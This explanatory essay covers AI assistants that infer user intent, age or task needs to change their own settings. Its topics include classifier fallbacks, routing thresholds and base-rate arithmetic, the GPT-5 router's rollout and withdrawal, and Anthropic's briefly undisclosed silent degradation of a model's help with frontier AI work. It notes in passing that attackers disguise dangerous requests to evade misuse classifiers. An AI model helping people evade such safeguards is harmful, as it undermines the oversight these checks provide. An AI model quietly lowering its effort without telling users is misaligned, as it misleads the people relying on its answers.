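# The risks of configuring AI systems by inferring what users want

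## How a guess about the user becomes a setting

Many AI systems change their behaviour based on a guess about the user. A chat assistant may pass a question to a slower, more capable model because the question looks hard, or withhold some material because the account seems to belong to a teenager. A system's configuration is the set of settings that govern its behaviour, such as which model answers, what instructions that model has, what it remembers and what it refuses. An inferred configuration is one that the system picks from a guess about the user rather than from the user's own instruction. Autocorrect and video recommendations have relied on such guesses for years. Chat assistants now use them for many more settings, and people disagree about whether they should.

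### One request from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacology student asks Claude Fable 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, how chemists isolated the part of a snake's venom that lowers blood pressure and turned it into a drug. The drug is captopril, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses as an example of good medicine that began with a dangerous substance.

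A signal is anything the system observes and treats as evidence about the user. The student's words are one signal, but there may be others. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for two sister models, explains that the automated checks also cover memory, files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

An upstream classifier, a smaller model that runs before the main system answers, turns these signals into a label or a probability. If the probability exceeds a set threshold, the configuration changes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 20% and the classifier estimates a 30% chance that the request belongs to the guarded area of biology. The system then hands the request to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, which writes the answer. Handing a flagged request to a less capable or more restricted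 model is called a fallback.

The guess can also affect later requests. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, if developers who build on Claude have switched fallback on, later turns of the same conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Even if the student's next question is harmless, Opus 5 will probably answer it too.

### Where the doubt disappears

The 30% probability is lost by the time Opus 5 starts writing. The record that a developer receives names the two models and a category such as "bio" or "cyber". (In June 2026 it named only the models, as the sample record in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows.) The record has no field for a probability, so a request that scored 21% looks the same as one that scored 99%.

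*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general problem. A component that receives only an earlier component's decision can look for signs of trouble and estimate the risk again, but it cannot recover the ambiguity that shaped the decision. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a survey, also concludes that later governance cannot restore a measure of uncertainty that was lost in a handover between components.

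*Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute's model-testing tool, Inspect, treats a request that a classifier has declined. Unless the tester changes the defaults or sets up a fallback, the declined task typically scores zero, as if the model had tried and failed. The classifier's guess about the purpose of a request can therefore lower the model's measured ability.

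*Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) works out the size of the loss for medical AI, and the algebra carries over to guesses about users. Let $Y$ be 1 if an account really belongs to someone under 18 and 0 if it does not. Let $S$ be the probability of that, given the classifier's full output. A later stage sees only the label $C$ and attaches some probability $T$ to it, while the true share of minors among accounts with that label is $g(C)$. Then the extra squared error from working with the label alone is

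$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-T)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(Y-S)^2] = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(S \mid C)] + \mathbb{E}[(g(C)-T)^2].$$

Suppose a group of accounts is all labeled "under 18". Half scored 55% and half scored 95%, so 75% of the group are minors. A later stage that treats the label as fact sets $T = 1$. The last term is then $(0.75 - 1)^2 = 0.0625$, which the operator can eliminate by measuring how often the label is correct and setting $T = 0.75$ instead. The other term, the spread of the scores around 75%, is 0.04. A stage that receives only the label can't remove this term, because it can't distinguish the accounts that scored 55% from those that scored 95%. That distinction matters because asking the user might have been the right response at 55% but a waste of time at 95%.

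Systems can keep the number. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offers developers a moderation tool that returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. In its documentation, OpenAI warns developers not to treat the scores as an automatic decision to block. But it also suggests starting with the flag for a first pass, and a developer in a hurry may well use only the flag.

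### What systems guess, and what they do with it

The guess about the pharmacology student concerned the student's intent. Systems also guess what a task needs and who the user is, and the evidence for these guesses differs considerably in quality.

The request itself often shows what a task needs. A router is the component that decides which model handles a request, and *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) distinguishes between routers that decide from the query alone and routers that look at a first answer before deciding whether to escalate. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tests a very simple rule on mathematics problems. A classifier estimates the probability $\hat{p}$ that a small model will answer correctly, and the router calls the larger, costlier model whenever $\hat{p} < \tau$. Adjusting the threshold $\tau$ trades money against accuracy.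 Since a mathematics problem has a right answer, the operator can later check whether the router chose well.

Personal details such as a user's age, job, tastes or home town are seldom clear from one request, so systems piece them together from the account's history. Intent is even harder to infer. In another of Anthropic's examples, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and a request for help with that can look the same whatever the sender plans to do next.

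In the assistants of 2025 and 2026, guesses of these kinds reach at least the following settings:

- Model choice: according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router picked between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, though OpenAI later ended automatic switching on its free and low-cost plans, as Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* reported.
- Reasoning effort: Claude itself judges how complex each request is and decides whether to reason before answering, Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider with which paying users choose the level.
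- Tone: the preferences that ChatGPT carries over from old conversations include instructions on how to respond, such as a request to stop mentioning a certain person, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*.
- Memory: ChatGPT compiles facts and preferences from past chats in the background, without waiting for a request to remember them, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* cautions that the summary open to the user may omit some of them.
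- Age-based limits: ChatGPT moves an account to a version for teenagers, with less graphic violence and romantic role-play, when a model estimates that its owner may be under 18.
- Misuse restrictions: classifiers like the one that caught the pharmacology student divert or block requests that look dangerous, above all in biology and cybersecurity.

Some of these settings serve the user and others restrict them, though the distinction is not always clear. Routing serves users who want quick answers, but it also saves the operator money. OpenAI presents its age limits as protection for teenagers, but they count as restrictions here because a teenager may not want them.

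When a system guesses about users in order to restrict them, the people it is looking for have a reason to fake the signals it relies on. Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Someone looking for a restaurant, by contrast, gains nothing by convincing ChatGPT that they live in another city.

So what users say about themselves becomes much weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the system can place an account in the teenage version even when its owner has already given a date of birth. An adult who wants to leave that version must provide something harder to fake, either a live selfie or a government identity document, which an outside company checks. Error rates also become less reliable, because a classifier that does well on ordinary users may do badly on the few who study it and adapt. Anthropic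 evidently expects some people to do this, since it charges developers for some of the requests its classifiers refuse, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around them.

Users can also word their prompts to influence a router. OpenAI's system card gives "think hard about this" as an example of a phrase that the GPT-5 router took into account, and a user could add it to every question. But doing so would only waste some computing power.

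### False positives, base rates and thresholds

scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page from the manual of a machine-learning library, divides classification into two jobs. One is to estimate a probability (how likely is rain tomorrow?) and the other is to decide what to do about it (take an umbrella?). Two people can agree on the forecast and still disagree about the umbrella.

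Suppose a classifier sorts 10,000 accounts, 500 of which belong to people under 18. All the counts are invented.

| | Labelled under 18 | Labelled adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really under 18 | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Really adult | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

The 950 adults in the "under 18" column are false positives, cases where the classifier assigns a label that does not apply. The 50 minors it misses are false negatives, cases where the label applies but the classifier does not assign it. The classifier is right about 9,000 of the 10,000 accounts, but 68% of the accounts it labels under 18 belong to adults.

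That happens because of the base rate, which is how common the thing being detected is among all cases (here, 5%). With a rarer target, an even larger share of the same classifier's flags are wrong. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier again catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it flags 90 harmful ones and 99,990 harmless ones. The phrase "false positive rate" is ambiguous for the same reason. In the table it could mean 10% (of adults) or 68% (of flagged accounts), and both figures describe the same 950 people.

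The operator can raise the threshold. Perhaps only 190 adults then get the wrong label, but the classifier misses 200 minors where it used to miss 50. Where the threshold belongs depends on what each mistake costs. If a false positive costs $c_{FP}$ and a false negative costs $c_{FN}$, acting on a probability $p$ is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}.$$

If missing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the system should restrict any user with more than a 10% chance of being a minor. If it is a thousand times as bad, the threshold falls to roughly 0.1%, and nearly everyone just above it will be an adult. A developer who sets the threshold that low is choosing to accept many false positives. Anthropic made a similar choice when it released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected to frustrate legitimate users but did so because it judged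 that misuse could be catastrophic. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that ChatGPT defaults to the safer version when the system is unsure of someone's age, which also means restricting some adults in order to miss fewer minors.

Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, and fallbacks on biology fell by about 85% in its own tests. That figure includes correct fallbacks as well as mistaken ones, so it doesn't exactly measure false positives. Anthropic's only statement about false negatives is that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful content.

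All this arithmetic assumes that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that of the cases it gives an 80% probability, 80% turn out to be true. A classifier that gave every account in the table a 5% chance of belonging to a minor would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration can also be lost even if the threshold stays the same. OpenAI warns users of its moderation tool that they may need to recalibrate any policy that relies on the scores when it upgrades the underlying model.

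### Four views

One view is that systems should infer what users want and act on it, because a good guess spares people the work of configuring anything. Another is that users should set the configuration themselves, or at least see every change. A third is that a system should ask the user whenever the answer would be useful enough to justify bothering them. A fourth is that nobody can tell what a person wants from behaviour alone, because the same behaviour fits many different wants.

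These views differ partly over values, such as how much control over a tool matters when the tool usually guesses right. But much of the disagreement is about facts. How often are the guesses wrong, and about whom? Do mistakes fade as a system collects more data about a person, or does a wrong guess change what that person sees and does next, creating evidence that supports the guess? Can current AI systems identify which questions are worth asking? Can anyone check an inferred configuration afterward?

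The case for inferring what users want and acting on it is strong if errors are rare and cancel out, and much weaker if they persist unnoticed. The case for asking users depends on whether systems can ask well. Low error rates would not by themselves answer the fourth view, because researchers often score a guess about what someone wants against what that person did next, which is also behaviour.

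When a setting is meant to restrict misuse, the user cannot have full control over it, because a restriction they could switch off would not restrict them. The designer still has to decide whether the system tells the user about the restriction and how an honest user can get it lifted.

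## The view that systems should infer and act

The idea of letting software infer what people want is much older than chat assistants. In 1997 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Laboratory, defended it in two public debates with Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who wanted users to direct their computers through visible and predictable controls. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates, including many of the arguments people now make for automatic settings.

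### Delegating to software

Maes said that twenty years earlier, a computer typically had one user, and every file was where that user had put it. By 1997 the screen gave access to the Web, a network that changed constantly and that nobody had organised. Many of its new users were consumers who couldn't program their video recorders. They also had more and more to keep track of, and people with too much to do eventually have to delegate. Maes argued that better controls wouldn't remove that need, just as she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if she had a perfect interface for doing it.

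Her remedy was the software agent, a program that learns a person's habits and interests, keeps running while the person does something else, and acts without waiting for a command. One agent from her laboratory, Letizia, recorded the web pages someone visited and picked out the keywords they had in common. It then searched the pages linked from the current one for matches. A user who often read about scuba diving might learn that an entertainment site had pages on diving in Florida, without telling the program about their interest in diving.

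People can also delegate a task without having the system guess what they want, as they did with Kasbah, another of the laboratory's agents. A student could tell Kasbah to sell a used CD, ask for $12, accept as little as $9 and lower the price only near the end of two months. Kasbah then haggled on those terms. Being busy is therefore a good reason to delegate a task, but it justifies letting the system guess the terms only if people can't or won't state them.

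### Why people leave settings alone

Few people can say how much computing a question about their tax return needs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, most users don't know that there are different AI models with different abilities, and those who do often can't tell which one suits which question. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ChatGPT's old menu of models a "very confusing mess".

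Asking people what they want has a drawback too. In September 2026 OpenAI changed how ChatGPT gets permission to use connected health data. More than 70% of the feature's users had chosen to let ChatGPT use the data without asking each time, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI therefore made new connections follow the user's general plugin setting, which allows low-risk actions by default. ChatGPT still asks before doing something sensitive, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner.

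The 70% figure is fairly good evidence that most of these users found repeated questions a nuisance, since OpenAI says they chose the option themselves. But nearly 30% may not have chosen it, and a new user who shares their view now has to find the setting. If people rarely change defaults, fitting the default to each person could work much better than giving everyone the same one, but wrong guesses will also usually stay in place.

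This problem arose early in recommender systems, which choose the films, songs or products a person sees. A film service can ask viewers to rate everything they watch, but many won't bother. It can instead use implicit feedback, which is evidence from things people do anyway, such as opening a page, finishing a film or buying a book. Implicit feedback takes no effort to give, covers people who would never fill in a form, and reflects their changing tastes.

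Recommenders can also suggest things people wouldn't have known to ask for, which a settings menu can't do. Firefly, an entertainment service that grew out of Maes's work, told its users about new films that might interest them. Shneiderman himself praised the technique behind it, collaborative filtering, which finds people with similar tastes and suggests what they liked.

A click is weak evidence of what someone wants, but a poor film suggestion wastes only a moment. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes replied that she had been working on problems where mistakes do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. By her reasoning, an agent can be wrong fairly often and still be useful when it picks web pages, but not when it helps to fly a plane. She also said that users must be able to understand an agent,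 bypass it and never feel out of control, and Shneiderman remarked that he could have written her slide on this himself.

### Why autocorrection usually works

Autocorrect acts on a guess before the user approves it, and most people leave it on. Someone types "teh", presses the space bar and sees "the". The change appears immediately in the line they are writing, and on many keyboards pressing backspace once restores the original, so a wrong correction usually takes a second or two to fix.

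Some arithmetic shows how much depends on noticing the change. Let $d$ be the chance that the user notices a wrong guess, $r$ the cost of undoing it, and $L$ the loss if nobody notices. On average, a wrong guess then costs

$$c = d\,r + (1-d)\,L.$$

The rule for setting a classifier's threshold also applies here. If a right guess benefits the user by $b$ and a wrong guess harms the user by $c$, the keyboard should act when the estimated probability that its guess is right exceeds $c/(b+c)$.

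Suppose, with invented numbers, that a right correction saves 4 seconds, undoing a wrong one takes 2 seconds, and a wrong one that goes unnoticed causes 30 seconds of confusion later. A writer who notices 95% of wrong corrections loses an average of 3.4 seconds on each, so the keyboard should make a correction whenever it is more than 46% likely to be right. If the writer notices only half of them, the average loss is 16 seconds and the threshold rises to 80%, even though the keyboard's guesses are just as accurate.

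On a phone, people often miss things. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* (2026)<!-- -->

 describes how mobile typists divide their visual attention between the keyboard and the text, so a correction can appear while they are looking at the keys. In June 2026 OpenAI changed its iPhone app so that last-second corrections take effect before a message goes out. That catches typos, but it leaves little time to catch a bad correction, although the sender can edit the message afterwards. A spreadsheet that turns gene names into dates may do it in thousands of cells that nobody looks at.

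Failed autocorrection does harm beyond lost time. Alharbi and Stuerzlinger (2022) found that autocorrection failures on smartphones directly affected people's frustration and how mentally and physically demanding they found the typing.

### What word suggestions save and cost

Word suggestions, the row of candidates above a phone's keyboard, look safer than autocorrection because nothing changes until the user taps one. They can save up to 45% of keystrokes. But people have to look at them, and *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* treats the row as another demand on a typist's attention.

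Quinn and Zhai (2016), in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, measured this trade-off by having people copy text with a keyboard that always showed suggestions, never showed them, or showed them only when a probability passed a threshold. When suggestions appeared more readily, people pressed fewer keys and liked the keyboard more, but they took longer on average.

A keyboard's word suggestions could save keystrokes but waste time. Suppose reading the row of suggested words takes 0.3 seconds and a useful suggestion saves 0.5 seconds of typing. If the row contains the right word half the time, each look takes 0.3 seconds but saves only 0.25 on average. With these invented numbers, suggestions save time only when the row has more than a 60% chance of containing the right word.

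Whether suggestions speed up typing also depends on the device and the typist. Very accurate suggestions speed people up on phones and tablets but not on desktop computers. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) compared image captions that people wrote with different kinds of suggestions, and found that suggestions did increase typing speed, though less for faster typists. Quinn and Zhai's participants had to reproduce a fixed text, whereas people writing captions could accept whatever word the keyboard offered. They seem to have done so, because captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system hadn't predicted, differences that measuring speed alone would not show.

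Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, applies the same idea to whole messages. Since October 2026, it has shown some subscribers a prediction of their next message, which they can accept with the Tab key and edit before sending. A wrong prediction does nothing unless the user accepts it, but reading a predicted message takes longer than reading a predicted word.

### The GPT-5 router from launch to withdrawal

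On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and turned ChatGPT into what it called "a single auto-switching system". According to the GPT-5 system card, a router chose between the fast model and the reasoning model based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the tools needed and whether the user explicitly asked for more thought. OpenAI continued to train the router on usage data, including when users switched models manually, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct.

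Some of this evidence probably came from an unrepresentative group. At launch, only paying users could choose GPT-5 Thinking from a menu, so free users could provide little data on model switching for training the router.

The Decoder reported that, shortly after the launch, Altman said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan. These figures are the best evidence from the router for the infer-and-act view, because at least seven times as many free users got the slower models without having to learn what a reasoning model was.

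Goldman reported that after the launch, developers complained of worse performance, many users resented what they saw as a loss of control, and some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. OpenAI said it had fixed bugs in the routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who has studied routers, believed that the system sometimes sent parts of one request to different models and combined subtly inconsistent answers, though he couldn't confirm it.

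The backlash is poor evidence of how many people objected to routing itself, because people had other reasons to be angry. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from the app at the same time, and old conversations reopened in the closest GPT-5 equivalent, as the software developer Willison (2025) noted. Some users had treated the old models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. William Falcon, who runs the company Lightning AI, thought the main problem was that GPT-5 didn't feel like a big advance.

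On August 12 OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and restored GPT-4o for all paid users. Altman still expected most people to want Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

To protect users, the router also sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October 2025 OpenAI said that an updated fast model handled these conversations just as well, and began sending them to that model so that people would get a quicker reply.

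On December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. They would get the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said the change was meant "to maximize choice". According to The Decoder, it also told WIRED that feedback showed these users preferred the standard chat experience. A person familiar with the matter said the router had also reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, and that reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Saving money was probably another reason. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described the change as a cost-saving measure and argued that OpenAI was almost certainly counting on many free users not to check which model they had.

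All of these reasons are consistent with the router having correctly identified which questions were hard. It could have done so and still given people answers they didn't want to wait for, because predicting what a question needs is different from predicting what the person asking it wants.

Paying users kept automatic switching longer, but OpenAI gradually made it less prominent. In March 2026 it moved Auto out of the main menu and into a setting. In August it added the thinking slider for Plus and Pro subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, the company also made the quick and slow modes more alike, so choosing more effort wouldn't feel like switching to a different model. In September it ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro, except for safety purposes. ChatGPT Business, the plan for companies, still has it.

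OpenAI has kept other automatic choices. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, could reason a little about harder questions without handing them to another model. GPT-6 can decide whether to answer with plain text, a diagram or an interactive tool such as a calculator. A bad choice of model is harder to notice than an unwanted diagram, which the user sees immediately. OpenAI also offers a setting on the web that reduces visual elements.

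### Were the router's mistakes cheap, visible and easy to undo?

The harm from a routing mistake depended on the question. Little was at stake if the router sent a question about a film to the weaker model, but someone asking about drug interactions might act on its answer. Sending an easy question to the slower model wasted the user's time. In ChatGPT Business, automatic reasoning may also use up a person's reasoning allowance while the menu still shows Instant, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*.

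Users could notice when the router used the slower model unnecessarily much more easily than when it wrongly kept a question on the fast model, because the first mistake made them wait. With the second, they never saw the better answer that the slower model might have given. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a switch from Instant to Thinking didn't always appear on screen when the reasoning was brief.

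An accident in January 2026 suggests how hard a drop in reasoning effort can be to spot. OpenAI unintentionally shortened the thinking time for people who had selected Extended, the setting for longer reasoning, while intentionally shortening it for two other settings. It restored the old level on February 4, after 25 days. A faulty update caused the drop, not a guess about users, but a router that assigned too little reasoning to a question would produce much the same signs.

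Paying users who suspected a bad choice could simply select Thinking and ask again, but people with a plausible wrong answer had no reason to do that. In the autocorrection formula, $r$ was small, but $d$ was probably low when the router kept a hard question on the fast model, so the average loss from that mistake depended mainly on $L$, the loss when nobody notices. The router was more like autocorrection on tasks where users could check the result, such as writing code that either runs or crashes.

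### Does continued use show satisfaction?

When people leave a router switched on, that is weak evidence that they like its choices. The case for inferring settings starts from the observation that people rarely change defaults. If that is true, many of them would leave the router on whether or not it served them well. For the same reason, we can't conclude much about whether free users were satisfied with the fast model from the fact that they stayed on it after December 2025.

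Altman's figures have a similar weakness. The rise from under 1% to 7% among free users largely reflects the router's own decisions, and a router that picked questions at random could have produced the same rise.

The reported fall in daily users is somewhat better evidence, because it measures a change in what people did. But it would mostly reflect mistakes that users could see. Users may leave if they tire of waiting, but come back the day after getting a quick, convincing answer that was wrong. A company that tuned its router to maximise daily use would therefore tend to favour speed, even on questions where the slower answer was worth the wait.

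A fairer test would be to take a random sample of requests, get answers from both models, and have people compare them without knowing which model wrote which. For mathematics or code, the operator could check which answers were right. OpenAI had some evidence of this kind, since the router's training data included preferences between responses and measured correctness, but Altman's figures showed only how much people used the reasoning models.

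Even a sincere preference can be hard to interpret. Quinn and Zhai's participants liked the suggestions that slowed them down. They may have misjudged their own speed, or they may have thought pressing fewer keys was worth a little extra time. Their choice of keyboard alone wouldn't show which.

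## The view that users should set the configuration or see every change

Ben Shneiderman, who opposed Maes in the 1997 debates, wanted people to make such choices themselves, using controls whose effects they can see. He had named this kind of interface "direct manipulation" in 1982. People point at objects on the screen, see each action take effect within about a tenth of a second, and can reverse it. One of his examples, FilmFinder, plotted 1,500 films by year and popularity. As someone dragged the slider for running time, the long films disappeared from the plot.

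Hardly anyone would want a slider for every setting of a chat assistant. A weaker version of the view lets the system choose some settings but requires it to show the user each change. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 were mostly about this weaker version, because the companies wanted to protect or restrict users and did not intend to let them control the settings.

### Predictability and responsibility

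In excerpts he published with Maes, Shneiderman pointed out that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms tend to switch off an automatic system when they are unsure what it will do. They are most likely to be unsure in an emergency, so they may switch off a system that could have helped them.

He also wanted users to take responsibility for what they did with a computer, and thought they would do so only if they felt in control of it. One example was his own camera, which Alan Wexelblat used to photograph one of the debates. Wexelblat pointed it at the stage, not knowing that it focused on a narrow area in the centre of the frame. The poster behind the speakers was in that area, so almost all the pictures were unusable. Shneiderman accepted part of the blame because he had not explained the camera. He thought Wexelblat might share the blame as the user, and the manufacturer might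 share it for a design that gave too little feedback.

Shneiderman did accept one kind of automatic adaptation, which he called "below the table", as long as users could still predict what the system would do. For example, computers constantly decide where on a disk to put the pieces of a file, and car engines adjust themselves to the temperature. Nobody needs to know about these changes, because the file still opens and the car still moves.

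His distinction works fairly well as a test for chat assistants. If two models give equally good answers to a question, switching between them is like moving a file to another part of the disk, but if one gives a worse answer, the switch changes something the user relies on. The GPT-5 router could have made both kinds of switch in a single conversation, and users had no easy way to tell them apart.

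### Mode errors

Someone who types a password with Caps Lock on makes what the psychologist Donald Norman called a mode error. The keystrokes are right for one state of the keyboard, but the keyboard is in another. *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* lists Norman's 1983 recommendation that a system make its state clearly available to the user, ideally in an unambiguous form.

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of a textbook by David Woods, Nadine Sarter and three colleagues, treats a mode error as a joint failure of person and machine. The person has lost track of the current mode, and the machine responds to the same input differently in different modes. Better training can help people keep track of the mode, but only a design change can make the machine respond consistently.

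With Caps Lock, the mode changes only when someone presses the key, but an airliner's flight computer can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude. Pilots who have touched nothing may therefore be wrong about what the aircraft is doing. In February 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after its crew realised too late that the automation had entered a descent mode that kept the engines at idle.

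A chat assistant that changes its own configuration creates the same kind of problem, though the user's mistake is usually trusting an answer too much rather than typing the wrong thing. Suppose an engineer picks the strongest model available because she doesn't have time to check a long calculation. If a weaker model answers without her knowledge, she still won't check the calculation, even though that decision was right only for the model she picked.

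Pilots at least train on the modes of their aircraft and have a display that names the current one. Even so, pilots in simulators have taken minutes to notice that an indication had vanished from an instrument they were looking at. People reading a chatbot's answer seem unlikely to do better at noticing that some of its usual quality is missing.

### An experiment with menus

*A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) measured how fast 27 undergraduates worked with three versions of a "split menu", which has a few items in a separate section at the top for quick access. People had argued for years about automatic and user-controlled interfaces, but nobody had compared how fast people worked with each.

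All three versions had room for four items at the top. In the static version, the experimenters chose the four items each person would need most often, and these never changed. In the adaptive version, the system kept two frequently used and two recently used items there, replacing them as the person worked. In the adaptable version, the top section started empty, and people could fill it by clicking arrows.

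To imitate real office work, Findlater and McGrenere based the task on 20 weeks of records of an administrative assistant's use of Microsoft Word. They disguised the menus so that familiarity with Word wouldn't help (the File menu became a list of cities). With each version, participants made 200 selections, took a break, and then repeated the same selections. During the break, they could rearrange the adaptable menu. The fastest third earned an extra $10.

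| Menu | First 200 selections | Same 200 again | People who liked it best | People who found it most frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 327 seconds | 307 seconds | 4 | 10 |
| Adaptive | 354 seconds | 332 seconds | 8 | 15 |
| Adaptable | 411 seconds | 319 seconds | 15 | 1 |

In the second round, people took about 8% longer with the adaptive menu than with the static one, whichever menu they had tried first. Six people complained that the adaptive menu was inconsistent. Moving an item to the top brings it closer, but people then have to look for it again.

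The adaptable menu did well when people adapted it. The 22 people who customised it took 301 seconds on average, almost the same as with the ideal static menu and 26 seconds less than with the adaptive one. Three of the other five never customised it, and two seem to have misunderstood how. Four of these five had received the adaptable menu first, before they had seen how much a well-arranged menu helps. Findlater and McGrenere concluded that people may need an example as well as easy controls. A follow-up study in *Comparing static, adaptable, and adaptive menus* (2004) tested whether earlier experience with other menus makes people more willing to customise, but it had little statistical power and found no significant effect.

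The experiment supports user control less strongly if set-up time is included. People spent an average of 142 seconds arranging the adaptable menu. It then saved them 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menu, so they would need about 1,100 selections to recover the set-up time, or roughly five months of the assistant's use of these menus. Over the whole experiment, including set-up, the adaptable menu took people about three minutes longer than the adaptive one.

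The static menu also had an advantage because the experimenters knew in advance what each person would select, which few real designers know. The adaptive menu used one simple rule, so the result can't show how a more accurate rule would have done. Findlater and McGrenere describe an earlier experiment by Greenberg and Witten in which people found names faster in an adaptive telephone directory than in a fixed one.

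People's preference for control was clearer than their gain in speed. Sixteen of the 27 thought they had been most efficient with the adaptable menu, although the static one was faster on average. They may have valued deciding for themselves, or they may have misjudged their speed, as Quinn and Zhai's participants perhaps did with word suggestions. There was also some support for automation, as eight people liked the adaptive menu best.

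### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025 some ChatGPT users noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing a new safety routing system (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics, the system could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle such topics with extra care. It routed each message separately, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

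Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many paying users were angry because ChatGPT kept switching them from the model they had picked, often GPT-4o, to another one. They couldn't turn the routing off at the time, and it wasn't very clear when the switches happened. One user described the model menu as "basically UI theater".

Naming the model on request is a poor substitute for notifying users of a switch. Users have to suspect a switch before they ask about it, and because the system decided separately for each message, one answer couldn't tell them which model wrote the other replies. The question "Which model are you?" also isn't emotional, so the default model might well have answered and truthfully named itself just after another model wrote the reply that made the user suspicious.

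A notice on every switch could have done harm, though. A person who has just written about suicidal thoughts might think the model changed because they had said something wrong. In its statement, OpenAI didn't give this as a reason for the lack of notices. There are also gentler ways to tell people, such as a small label under the answer. A label would also have helped users who weren't in distress to report the classifier's mistake.

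### The silent safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In its announcement, the company listed three areas in which classifiers would send requests to a weaker model (cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities) and promised that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs." It disclosed a fourth restriction only in the system card, a 319-page safety document. That restriction applied to the development of frontier LLMs (the most advanced language models), including training infrastructure and the design of specialised chips.

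*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original passage in full. Fable 5 would still answer requests of this kind, but less effectively, and the user would receive no notice. Anthropic said it could do this by modifying the prompt, using a steering vector (numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction), or fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

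Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without matching safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a technical barrier against those most willing to break them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, adds that for national security reasons, the company didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their own AI chips.

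The 0.03% figure doesn't show how often the classifier was wrong. Out of a million requests, the safeguard would affect 300. If 270 of those came from people building frontier models, the classifier was quite precise. If only 30 did, it was wrong about nine out of ten of the requests it flagged, and the share of traffic affected would still be 0.03%.

The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes critics including open-source developers, a former White House adviser and a former Anthropic employee. On June 10 Anthropic apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It said it would now visibly route flagged requests about frontier development to Opus 4.8, as it already did with requests about biology and cybersecurity, and would give developers using the API a reason for each refusal.

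The next day Anthropic revised the system card. A changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that the safeguard and its description have changed, but the sentences about hiding the safeguard from users are gone. Readers can still find them in copies, such as the excerpt Willison (2026) posted on June 10.

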